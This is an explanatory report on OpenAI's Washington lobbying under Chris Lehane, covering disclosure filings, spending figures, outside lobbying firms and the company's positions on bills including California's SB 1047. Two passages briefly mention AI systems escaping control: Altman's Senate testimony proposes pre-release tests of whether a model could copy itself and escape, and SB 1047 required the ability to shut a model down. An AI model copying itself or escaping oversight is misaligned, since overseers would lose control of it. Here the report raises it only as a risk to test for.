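# OpenAI's lobbying in Washington under Chris Lehane, 2023–2025

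## How OpenAI built a Washington operation, and Chris Lehane's part in it

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In the months that followed, it dealt with the US government mainly through its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a handful of policy staff. It registered its first federal lobbyist in October 2023 and reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Chris Lehane, a Democratic political strategist, joined the company in April 2024 and took over its global policy work that August. Critics say OpenAI asked for regulation while opposing actual bills, and that it sought to capture its regulators. Defenders see the same conduct as ordinary engagement with government.

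Lobbying commonly means any effort to sway officials, but US federal law defines it more narrowly. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995, organisations must register the people who lobby federal officials for them about laws, rules and other government decisions, and must report their spending and topics every quarter. Federal preemption means that a federal rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. For an AI company, it could replace dozens of sets of state rules with one federal set, or with very little if Congress blocks the state rules without replacing them. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Because capture is an outcome, heavy lobbying alone does not prove it.

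### Washington before Lehane

Anna Makanju ran OpenAI's policy work when ChatGPT came out. She is a lawyer who held national security posts in the Obama administration, including Russia director at the National Security Council and special adviser to then Vice President Joe Biden. She later worked at SpaceX and at Facebook, where she dealt with election interference and content rules. According to *Anna Makanju*, a Stanford Law School alumni profile, she joined OpenAI in about 2021 as head of public policy and then became vice president of global affairs.

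Her team was tiny, and Altman did much of the talking himself. By early June 2023 he had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress, Vice President Kamala Harris and cabinet members, according to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023). In January he previewed GPT-4, the company's next model, at an off-the-record breakfast for lawmakers. In May he spoke for two and a half hours at a Capitol dinner that a Democrat and a Republican hosted for 60 House members. He had ChatGPT draft a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts. The next morning he testified to a Senate panel and asked for regulation of his industry.

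Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired that panel, found Altman's manner "so refreshing". Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, thought it was too early to praise the company much. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford fellow and former member of the European Parliament, told The New York Times that Altman's proposals for testing and licensing (requiring government permission before building or releasing certain AI models) could benefit established AI companies such as his own. She made this early version of the regulatory capture charge more than ten months before Lehane joined.

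The newspaper called Altman's tour a lobbying blitz, but the tour does not appear in federal lobbying filings. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2023 that OpenAI had disclosed no lobbying of Congress before the fourth quarter of that year. This does not necessarily mean that anyone broke the rules. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Testimony to a congressional committee does not count as a contact. A chief executive can therefore meet many lawmakers without qualifying as a lobbyist.

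OpenAI's formal Washington operation began in October 2023, when the company hired Chan Park, previously Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs. Park became OpenAI's only in-house registered lobbyist. (Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* dates the hire to November and describes Park's job as leading policy and partnerships for the United States and Canada.) DLA Piper, a law firm that had coached Altman since the spring, also began federal lobbying for OpenAI in October. A second firm, Akin Gump, started on 21 November with a team that included Reggie Babin, a former chief counsel to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. By March 2024 a third firm, Hogan Lovells, had registered Norm Coleman, a former Republican senator, to lobby for OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI expands its communications operation* (2024) reported that month that the company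 had also hired Liz Bourgeois, its first communications employee based in Washington.

OpenAI registered to lobby about six months before Lehane arrived, and the operation's early growth was not his work. The company hired its first in-house lobbyist, three outside firms and a Washington press officer while Makanju was in charge of global affairs.

### Lehane's earlier campaigns

In the 1990s, Lehane made his name as a lawyer and spokesman in a small Clinton White House unit that handled the investigations of the president. The journalist Issie Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, credits him with the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy", which the Clintons' side used for the network of conservative attacks on them. He was Al Gore's press secretary in the 2000 presidential campaign. In 2012 he co-wrote a book of ten rules for damage control, the seventh of which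 is "Respond with Overwhelming Force".

From 2015 to 2022, Lehane ran policy and public affairs at Airbnb while cities were trying to limit short-term rentals to protect housing. Airbnb enlisted its customers to lobby against the limits. In Boston, for example, it emailed many local users and urged them to write to City Hall against restrictions proposed by Michelle Wu, a city councillor who later became mayor.

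Lehane next joined Haun Ventures, a crypto investment firm, in 2022 and helped to set up Fairshake, a super PAC for the industry. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. A former employee of the crypto exchange Coinbase told Charles Duhigg of *The New Yorker* that Fairshake had almost no interest in explaining crypto to voters. The former employee said the method was "hitting politicians where they are most sensitive", meaning re-election. Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024) relayed the passage.

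Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Lapowsky that crypto had been "on the brink of extinction in the US" until Lehane helped change Washington's stance on it. Choi is not a neutral judge, because Coinbase was a major contributor to Fairshake and Lehane has sat on Coinbase's board since July 2024, about three months after he started at OpenAI.

It is harder to establish how far Lehane used these methods in AI. Lapowsky interviewed 18 people, including several of his admirers, and still often found it hard to know what role, if any, he had played in a particular tactic. The clearest example is Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC modeled on Fairshake that launched in August 2025 with his input.

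### From adviser to head of policy

Lehane told Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman’s political ‘guru’ on the US election*, that he knew Altman only a little before ChatGPT. They met when Altman was at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator Airbnb came from, where Lehane gave talks about policy and communications. After ChatGPT's sudden success, Lehane contacted Altman a couple of times to offer advice. He compared Altman's position to that of a long-shot candidate who wins a presidential nomination and suddenly has everyone watching.

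Lehane took on a larger role in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him within days. Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". According to a 2026 *New Yorker* article reproduced on Readwise, Lehane joined the effort, sometimes for hours a day, along with the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's co-founder Brian Chesky. Lapowsky describes Lehane as a consultant at this stage.

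Lehane joined OpenAI in April 2024 as vice president of public works. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) dates his arrival to the week of 26 April and describes a company already expanding its lobbying, policy and messaging teams. Makanju still ran global affairs.

That changed at the end of August, when OpenAI made Lehane vice president of global policy (Tanna, 2024, *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, Reuters) and Makanju became vice president of global impact. Bourgeois, speaking for the company, presented the change as part of a restructuring for a new phase of growth. *OpenAI Appoints Political Veteran Chris Lehane as Head of Global Policy* (Agarwal, 2024) reported that Makanju would work on making OpenAI's technology accessible around the world and remain a key contact for governments.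 But a former employee told Lapowsky that OpenAI had moved her involuntarily into a less prominent job. The company declined to comment on personnel. The former employee's account rests on one anonymous source, but the new titles are compatible with it, since Makanju had led global affairs for three years and no longer did.

The date of the handover also matters in judging Lehane's responsibility for OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. OpenAI told Lapowsky that it had opposed the bill before Lehane officially took the policy role, but he had been a vice president at the company since April.

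His current title, chief global affairs officer, is slightly newer. Albergotti still called him head of global policy on 30 October 2024, while Palazzolo used the new title in about January 2025, in *OpenAI Starts Its Trump Strategy; CES Shows Not Everything Needs AI*. By March he was taking the company's requests to the Trump administration in person. He had been at the White House the week before he spoke to Axios for *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). OpenAI's memo to the administration asked, among other things, for preemption of state AI laws. Lehane still held the post in November 2026, when he circulated a memo on AI as an issue in the 2028 presidential election (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*).

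### The size of the team

OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles policy and government relations, grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 by June 2024, and the company planned to have 50 by the end of that year. *Computing* took these figures from the *Financial Times* and called the group a lobbying team. That label can mislead, because the count includes staff in Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil and the United Kingdom as well as the United States, and most of them are not registered US lobbyists. Some of their work had nothing to do with Congress. For example, during talks on the European Union's AI Act, the company had argued that some of its models should not be classed as "high risk" under the law.

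The growth is almost twelvefold, but from a very low base. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, recalled that the company had just three people on public policy when ChatGPT already had 100 million users, and that someone senior who wanted to talk might find nobody free to answer the phone. The policy staff grew unusually fast even for OpenAI, which, Lehane told Albergotti, went from about 700 people to almost 2,000 in the year to October 2024.

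Most of the rise to 35 happened under Makanju. By June 2024, Lehane had been at OpenAI for about two months and did not yet run policy. He would have overseen most of the planned expansion to 50, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a later count, so whether it reached 50 is unknown.

Makanju told the *Financial Times* that the company was not setting out to "get in there and quash regulations", because its goal was broad benefit and not maximum profit. Some people in the industry saw a shift from specialists in AI policy to general technology lobbyists. The hires partly support that view, since Park came from Microsoft and Lehane from Airbnb and crypto. But Makanju herself had come from Facebook, so OpenAI was hiring from established technology companies well before the team grew.

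In July 2024, between Lehane's arrival and his promotion, OpenAI also joined BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and the AI start-up Cohere, as Semafor reported. The group lobbies in its own name for positions its members share, which gave OpenAI another route to officials besides its own staff and the firms it paid. BSA was already calling for federal AI rules because state legislatures were considering hundreds of proposals. This was not a demand for preemption, since federal rules do not automatically displace state laws, but it arose from the same complaint about many states legislating at once.

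OpenAI kept hiring in 2026. Ann O'Leary, a former chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, became vice president of global policy in January, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). Lehane's global affairs team also gained three state policy specialists, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. In November the company recruited Jill Hazelbaker from Uber to take over communications, which Lehane had run on an interim basis since January, and she reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Forlini's *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications* (2026).

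## What the federal disclosure filings show

The federal filings cover only a small part of OpenAI's global affairs team, but they are the firmest evidence about the company's work in Washington. Someone at OpenAI or a hired firm signs each filing under a legal duty to report accurately, and together the filings give a dollar figure for lobbying in every quarter since late 2023.

### How a report under the Lobbying Disclosure Act works

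An organisation whose own employees lobby registers as its own client. An outside lobbying firm files a separate registration for each client. Since January 2025, an organisation with in-house lobbyists has not had to register if it expects to spend $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter. Registrants name each person who meets the test for lobbying contacts and working time. They also list certain government posts the person held in the previous 20 years, including many congressional staff jobs.

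After registering, lobbying firms and organisations that lobby for themselves report every quarter. Firms report their income from each client, while organisations report their lobbying expenses. Both give a "good faith estimate" rounded to the nearest $10,000, so the figures are less exact than audited accounts. Filers also choose codes for the broad subjects they lobbied on, such as CPI for the computer industry or CPT for copyright, patents and trademarks. Under each code, they describe the specific issues and list the lobbyists who worked on them and the houses of Congress and agencies they contacted.

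Filers do not have to break down their total lobbying spending by issue, name the officials they met or state which side they took. The filings can therefore show that OpenAI lobbied on a bill, but not whether it supported it.

The Act's definitions also exclude state lobbying, such as OpenAI's dealings with California's legislature over SB 1047, as well as advertising and campaigns to win over the public. Companies may instead use tax-code definitions, which include some of this work, so two companies' totals are not always strictly comparable. The filings don't name executives who spend too little of their time on lobbying. Election spending doesn't count as lobbying either. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to President Trump's political action committee. That is more than eight times what OpenAI reported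 for federal lobbying in all of 2025.

### The report for the fourth quarter of 2025

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on 20 January, put the company's lobbying spending for the last three months of 2025 at $890,000 and listed four lobbyists: Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas, Justin Oswald and Meghan Dorn. All four had worked in Congress, according to Legis1, a website that covers lobbying. Park had been general counsel for the Senate Judiciary Committee, Rimkunas deputy chief of staff to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, and Oswald chief of staff to the Democratic representative Grace Meng. Dorn had worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

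Lehane is not on the list, so the filings are nearly useless for measuring his personal part in the work. His absence is not a sign of a breach, since an executive can direct a lobbying strategy and visit the White House without reaching the law's threshold for time spent lobbying.

OpenAI described the issues it lobbied on in broad terms. Under the computer industry code, it wrote "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". Under science and technology, it used the same words but replaced copyright with privacy. Under the copyright code, where only Dorn and Rimkunas were active, it wrote only "Artificial intelligence, copyright". The company reported lobbying both houses of Congress under all three codes, the White House under two of them, and the Commerce and Labor departments under science and technology alone.

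In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order meant to limit state AI laws. Lehane had asked the administration for federal preemption of those laws in March. OpenAI's lobbyists contacted the White House that quarter about "artificial intelligence", which could cover the order, the company's data centres or something else. The report contains no mention of state laws or preemption.

### Spending by quarter

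Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on a research site, lists all of the company's in-house lobbying figures through 2025. The page has no named author, so its figures need checking, but most of them match other sources. Bloomberg Law reported $340,000 for the first quarter of 2024, up 30%, which implies about $260,000 for the quarter before. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending* (2025) gives the same figures as Ithildin for the first two quarters of 2025, and Legis1 gives the same figure for the third. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, gives $1.02 million for the first quarter of 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives $1.2 million for the second.

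OpenAI's reported federal lobbying expenses, in thousands of dollars:

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Full year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | 260 | 260 |
| 2024 | 340 | 460 or 480 | 450 or 430 | 510 | 1,760 |
| 2025 | 560 | 620 | 920 | 890 | 2,990 |
| 2026 | 1,020 | 1,200 | | | |

The uncertain entries for the second and third quarters of 2024 add up to $910,000 whichever pair of figures is used. *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from that year, put the first half at $800,000, which leaves $460,000 for the second quarter. Ithildin lists $480,000 and marks the report as amended. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI first reported $460,000 and later raised it. If so, the correct third-quarter figure is $430,000, and the alternative of $450,000 comes from subtracting the old half-year total from the new annual one.

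OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in the last quarter of 2023 and $1.76 million in all of 2024. Its registration took effect on 3 October 2023, and it reported nothing for the previous nine months. The widely quoted, almost sevenfold increase therefore compares one quarter with four. OpenAI spent an average of $440,000 a quarter in 2024, about 1.7 times the rate of late 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) calculated a further rise of nearly 70% in 2025, based on two complete years.

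OpenAI's quarterly lobbying spending grew at about the same dollar pace before and after Lehane took over policy in the third quarter of 2024. Between late 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, it rose by $200,000 or a little more, which is about $100,000 a quarter. From the third quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, it rose by roughly $90,000 a quarter. The figures therefore only partly support the Revolving Door Project's description of the increase as an expansion under Lehane's leadership. The growth started before he took over, though it continued for much longer under him and the totals became large.

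Lobbying spending has continued to grow in 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news arm of the Project On Government Oversight, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 ore, gave a lower total of nearly $6 million for the same companies. It reported record spending by all three, which would put OpenAI above $1.2 million.

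### Why larger totals circulate

Most of the higher totals for OpenAI seem to come from adding its own reports to those of its outside lobbying firms. An organisation with in-house lobbyists should include the fees it pays to outside firms in its own expenses, and the firms report the same fees as income, so the combined total counts those fees twice if the organisation followed the rule.

Legis1's total of $5.33 million up to September 2025 closely fits this explanation. OpenAI's own reports for the period add up to $4.12 million. Adding the $600,000 that Legis1 lists for DLA Piper and the $590,000 it lists for Akin Gump brings the sum to $5.31 million. One or two amended reports could account for the remaining $20,000. Ithildin explicitly adds outside fees and reaches about $6.95 million by the end of 2025, compared with $5.01 million in OpenAI's own reports.

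*AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, a paper by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, puts OpenAI's 2023 lobbying spending at $380,000. That is $120,000 more than OpenAI itself reported, and the difference could plausibly be the first fees billed by two outside firms. For 2024, the paper gives $1.13 million, well below the $1.76 million OpenAI reported. The paper's figure may cover only the first half of the year. OpenAI reported $800,000 for those months, and on Ithildin's figures DLA Piper and Akin Gump would have earned between $260,000 and $340,000, for a total of $1.06 million to $1.14 million.

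Outside fees probably also explain the gap between the two totals for the third quarter of 2026. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' individual figures in The Next Web add up to $4.42 million.

Spending by OpenAI's nonprofit is another possible explanation, though a weaker one. In July 2025, Axios reported that the nonprofit had spent $150,000 in the second quarter lobbying on AI research and development, on top of the for-profit company's $620,000. This was probably a fee to Miller Strategies, an outside firm that registered its client as "OpenAI", without the "OpCo, LLC" that marks the operating company. LegiList, a lobbying database, lists only Miller Strategies' filings under the shorter name. The amount also matches the $150,000 that the Revolving Door Project found OpenAI paid the firm in the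 first quarter of 2026.

The nonprofit discloses lobbying on its annual tax return. In *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, Wiggers (2024) sought the records behind those entries for 2020 to 2023 under the Freedom of Information Act. Tax law defines lobbying differently from the LDA, so an entry for a year before 2023 would not contradict the absence of LDA reports for that year.

The spending totals in OpenAI's own filings are the best single measure of its federal lobbying, because they all come from the same form and should already include the fees paid to outside firms. If they do, Miller Strategies and Akin Gump together received $230,000 of the $1.02 million OpenAI reported for early 2026, or more than a fifth.

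### The outside firms and their lobbyists

OpenAI had hired four outside firms by the end of 2024. The lobbyists' former posts listed below come from Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023), Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024), Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) and, for DLA Piper, ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. ProPublica's page does not name the firm that employed Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, but it was almost certainly DLA Piper, because OpenAI's other firms at the time had registered different people.

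| Firm | Work began | Lobbyists and main former government posts |
|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | October 2023 | Tony Samp, senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich (Democrat); Steven Phillips, none listed |
| Akin Gump | 21 November 2023 | Ed Pagano, Senate liaison in the Obama White House and chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy (Democrat); Reggie Babin, chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer (Democrat); Casey Higgins, policy aide and trade counsel to House Speaker Paul Ryan (Republican); Hans Rickhoff, none listed |
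| Hogan Lovells | 11 January 2024 | Norm Coleman, US senator from 2003 to 2009 (Republican) |
| Miller Strategies | 11 November 2024 | Jonathan Hiler, director of legislative affairs for Vice President Mike Pence and legislative director to Senator Tom Cotton (both Republicans); Jeffrey Miller, none listed |

Nearly all the lobbyists on the first two teams who had listed government posts had worked for Democrats, who then held the White House and the Senate. Miller Strategies started lobbying for OpenAI six days after Trump won the 2024 election, and its only lobbyist with listed posts had worked for Republicans. OpenAI was evidently buying access to whoever was about to govern. Many other clients did the same. Bloomberg Government found that Ballard Partners, a firm with close ties to Trump, increased its lobbying revenue by more than 350% in 2025, to over $88 million.

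Miller Strategies also listed the code for energy in its registration, which Akin Gump and Hogan Lovells had not done for OpenAI. This fits OpenAI's growing need for electricity and data centres, although the registration describes the specific issues only as "General issues related to artificial intelligence research and deployment".

According to Ithildin, OpenAI paid Miller Strategies $80,000 to $150,000 a quarter, Akin Gump about $80,000, and DLA Piper $50,000 to $90,000. Ithildin records only a registration for Hogan Lovells, so Coleman may have had a smaller role than his name suggests. OpenAI may also have hired a fifth firm, Mercury Public Affairs, whose lobbyists include the former Democratic congresswoman Cheri Bustos. Congress.wiki's *open ai* lists Mercury's filings for a client spelled "Open AI", but it is unclear whether this is the same company.

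The public learns which lobbying firms OpenAI has hired weeks after they start work. Akin Gump signed its registration a month after starting, Miller Strategies more than five weeks after, and Hogan Lovells eight weeks after.

### From named bills to general topics

In 2024, filings for OpenAI often named bills. ProPublica lists four from the work of Samp and Phillips:

- the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, sponsored by the Republican senator John Thune, which would have set transparency and accountability rules for some AI systems;
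- the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, against deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates;
- the CREATE AI Act, from Heinrich, to give researchers access to computing power and data;
- the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, from the Democratic representative Ted Lieu, on how federal agencies manage the risks of AI.

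Samp was lobbying on a bill whose sponsor had once employed him. Clients pay for this kind of access, but it is legal, and the filing does not show what, if anything, Samp asked Heinrich's office for.

OpenAI's in-house reports were also more specific then. According to Ithildin, they repeatedly cited the NO FAKES Act, which would make people and companies liable for unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, and the report for the last quarter of 2024 named the Klobuchar bill. The reports also cited the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, according to Legis1. A year later, OpenAI named no bills.

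Part of the change was unavoidable, because every bill that had not become law expired when a new Congress began in January 2025. But members of the new Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, according to POGO, and other organisations did name bills in their reports. Axios noted that the Motion Picture Association and the Recording Industry Association of America both listed the NO FAKES Act for the second quarter of 2025. Anthropic's report for that quarter was also more specific than OpenAI's, listing work on export controls and on the AI provisions of that year's big budget bill.

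The Lobbying Disclosure Act calls for bill numbers "to the maximum extent practicable". OpenAI's lobbyists may have spent the end of 2025 in general conversations about AI, in which case the broad wording would be accurate. Either way, the later reports don't help much in testing the charge that the company asked for regulation while opposing actual bills. The 2024 reports name the bills it was following, which a reader can compare with its letters and testimony.

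### OpenAI's spending beside that of other companies

OpenAI spent $2.99 million on lobbying in 2025, a modest amount by the standards of large technology companies. Meta spent $26.29 million, nearly nine times as much and more than any other company in any industry, according to Bloomberg figures in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. But these companies lobby on many subjects besides AI, including content moderation, digital taxes and privacy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so the gap in spending on AI policy alone is probably smaller.

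Anthropic is a closer match because it also mainly develops AI models. Its spending rose more than 330% in 2025 to $3.1 million, slightly more than OpenAI's, Bloomberg Government found. In 2024 it had spent well under half as much as OpenAI. Its lead widened in the first quarter of 2026, when it spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The gap grew again in the second quarter, to $1.97 million against $1.2 million. Meta still spent far more than either, with $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

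Judging by these figures, OpenAI does not appear to have bought influence on an unusual scale through registered lobbying, but spending is a poor guide to results. Nvidia and OpenAI each spent $620,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and Axios judged that Nvidia was winning major victories in Washington despite spending less than other technology giants. OpenAI also had well-funded opponents on copyright, one of its main lobbying topics. The Recording Industry Association of America spent $1.9 million that quarter, about three times OpenAI's total, and the Motion Picture Association spent $690,000.

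## What OpenAI told lawmakers, bill by bill

OpenAI's lobbying filings don't show which side it took on a bill, but its letters and testimony usually do. Readers can use them to test the charge that the company asked for regulation while opposing actual bills. If it did, it may have changed its mind, wanted federal rules all along and opposed only state ones, or supported regulation in general but no particular version of it. OpenAI's documents fit different explanations at different dates.

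### A federal licence, May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) urged the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability level. He also wanted companies to test such models internally and externally before release and publish the results.

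Altman was more specific when senators questioned him, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three rules they would make. Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. Another witness, IBM's Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency, so Altman's proposal was not simply a shared industry position.

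Sam Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is generally smarter than people, and not for the models that existed then. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. He said the easiest threshold would be the computing power used to build a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

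Even with those limits, the proposal was detailed enough to go beyond general support for regulation, but Congress did not create the agency.

### Three Senate bills, July 2024

OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills on 30 July 2024 (Louisy, 2024, *OpenAI endorses three US Senate bills that could shape AI policy*). Makanju, who still ran global affairs, announced the decision on LinkedIn, according to McKay's *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*.

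The main bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have given a legal basis to the US AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department. The institute would have written voluntary standards and guidelines, according to *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz. The other two were the CREATE AI Act, on research access, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act, which would have funded AI training.

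These bills mainly funded research, education and standard-setting. As described, none would have required developers to test a model, submit to an audit or get permission to release anything. Yet three weeks later OpenAI cited the first, which covered voluntary standards, as an example of bills in Congress "to regulate frontier AI models", meaning the most advanced ones.

Supporting modest bills does not contradict asking for a licence, and a company may reasonably back bills that have some chance of passing. But Mintz thought even these bills were unlikely to pass before that Congress ended, and none of the three became law.

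### SB 1047: what the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. Until 2027, its final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, write a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

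Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to California's attorney general within 72 hours and let employees take concerns to the state without retaliation. The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

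Much of this resembles what Altman had described to the Senate 15 months earlier.

| | Altman's proposals, May 2023 | SB 1047, final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above a threshold of capability or computing power | Above a threshold of computing power and cost |
| Decision to release | A federal agency grants a licence | The developer decides, but may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
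| Safety tests | Government sets tests that models must pass | The developer designs tests in its own protocol |
| Audits | By independent experts | By an independent auditor, every year from 2026 |
| Enforcement | Loss of the licence | Lawsuits by the state attorney general |

SB 1047 was milder than Altman's plan in one central respect, because developers would not have needed permission to release a model. But it would have exposed them to damages and penalties, and it was a state bill.

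### SB 1047: the argument over who should regulate

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, set out the company's opposition in a letter to Wiener on 21 August, a week before the legislature passed the bill (OpenAI, 2024). He mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attack is a matter of national security and federal agencies have the relevant expertise. He said that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thinly. Kwon also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that engineers and companies would leave California. He accepted state laws on narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

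Wiener replied the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". This was nearly right. Kwon objected to the safety protocols and a new state board for frontier models because a state would be in charge of them. He did not call the protocols unworkable or the tests too strict.

Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the issue, but he doubted that it would. He pointed out that California would have no data privacy law if it had waited for Congress to pass one. He also noted that the bill covered every company doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving away. Kwon had quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from California, who feared that companies would move elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Wiener's reply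 addressed only the first possibility, since a company could still have chosen not to release its models in the state.

Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, made the inconsistency charge directly the next day. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they told Governor Newsom and legislative leaders that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They argued that the bill mostly required what OpenAI had already promised to do voluntarily. They contrasted the company with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

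Kwon answered this charge in his letter by saying that OpenAI supported regulation, but by the federal government. This was consistent with Altman's 2023 proposal, which was for a federal agency. But as Saunders and Kokotajlo pointed out, Congress could still override California's law. SB 1047 had a clause giving way to any federal law that preempted it. OpenAI could have accepted the bill as a stopgap while it campaigned for federal rules.

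Kwon's points about scarce experts and conflicting state laws are a partial reply, because those problems would begin at once, whatever Congress did later. They would be more persuasive if OpenAI had been backing a binding federal alternative. He cited the Biden administration's executive order on AI, the companies' voluntary commitments, and the three Senate bills, but none of these did what SB 1047 would have done. OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent, but following it in August 2024 would have left most of the bill's requirements without legal force anywhere in the United States.

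In early September, some OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company signed an open letter to Newsom supporting the bill, Lapowsky reported, and Kwon sent a note encouraging staff to sign if they wanted to.

### SB 1047: the veto

The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to two releases from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

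Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected the company's main argument. Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in the national security side of AI. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, arguing that smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous and that the public could get a false sense of security. He also thought it wrong to apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He did share OpenAI's worry about innovation, and his published reasons may not have been his only ones, so it is unclear from his veto message how much the company's lobbying influenced him.

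The letter's date and Kwon's signature support OpenAI's statement that it opposed the bill before Lehane was appointed to the policy post. But Lehane held that post for most of the month in which the company pressed Newsom for a veto. According to Lapowsky, OpenAI reportedly paused plans to expand its San Francisco offices during that time. The company declined to comment on those plans.

### The AI Action Plan, March 2025

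The new Trump administration invited comments on a national AI strategy, and Lehane (2025) submitted OpenAI's to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on 13 March. He complained about the 781 AI bills in the states and proposed a partnership between government and AI companies. The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps through a remodelled AI Safety Institute, and would help test models and share classified intelligence about threats. Companies would take part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

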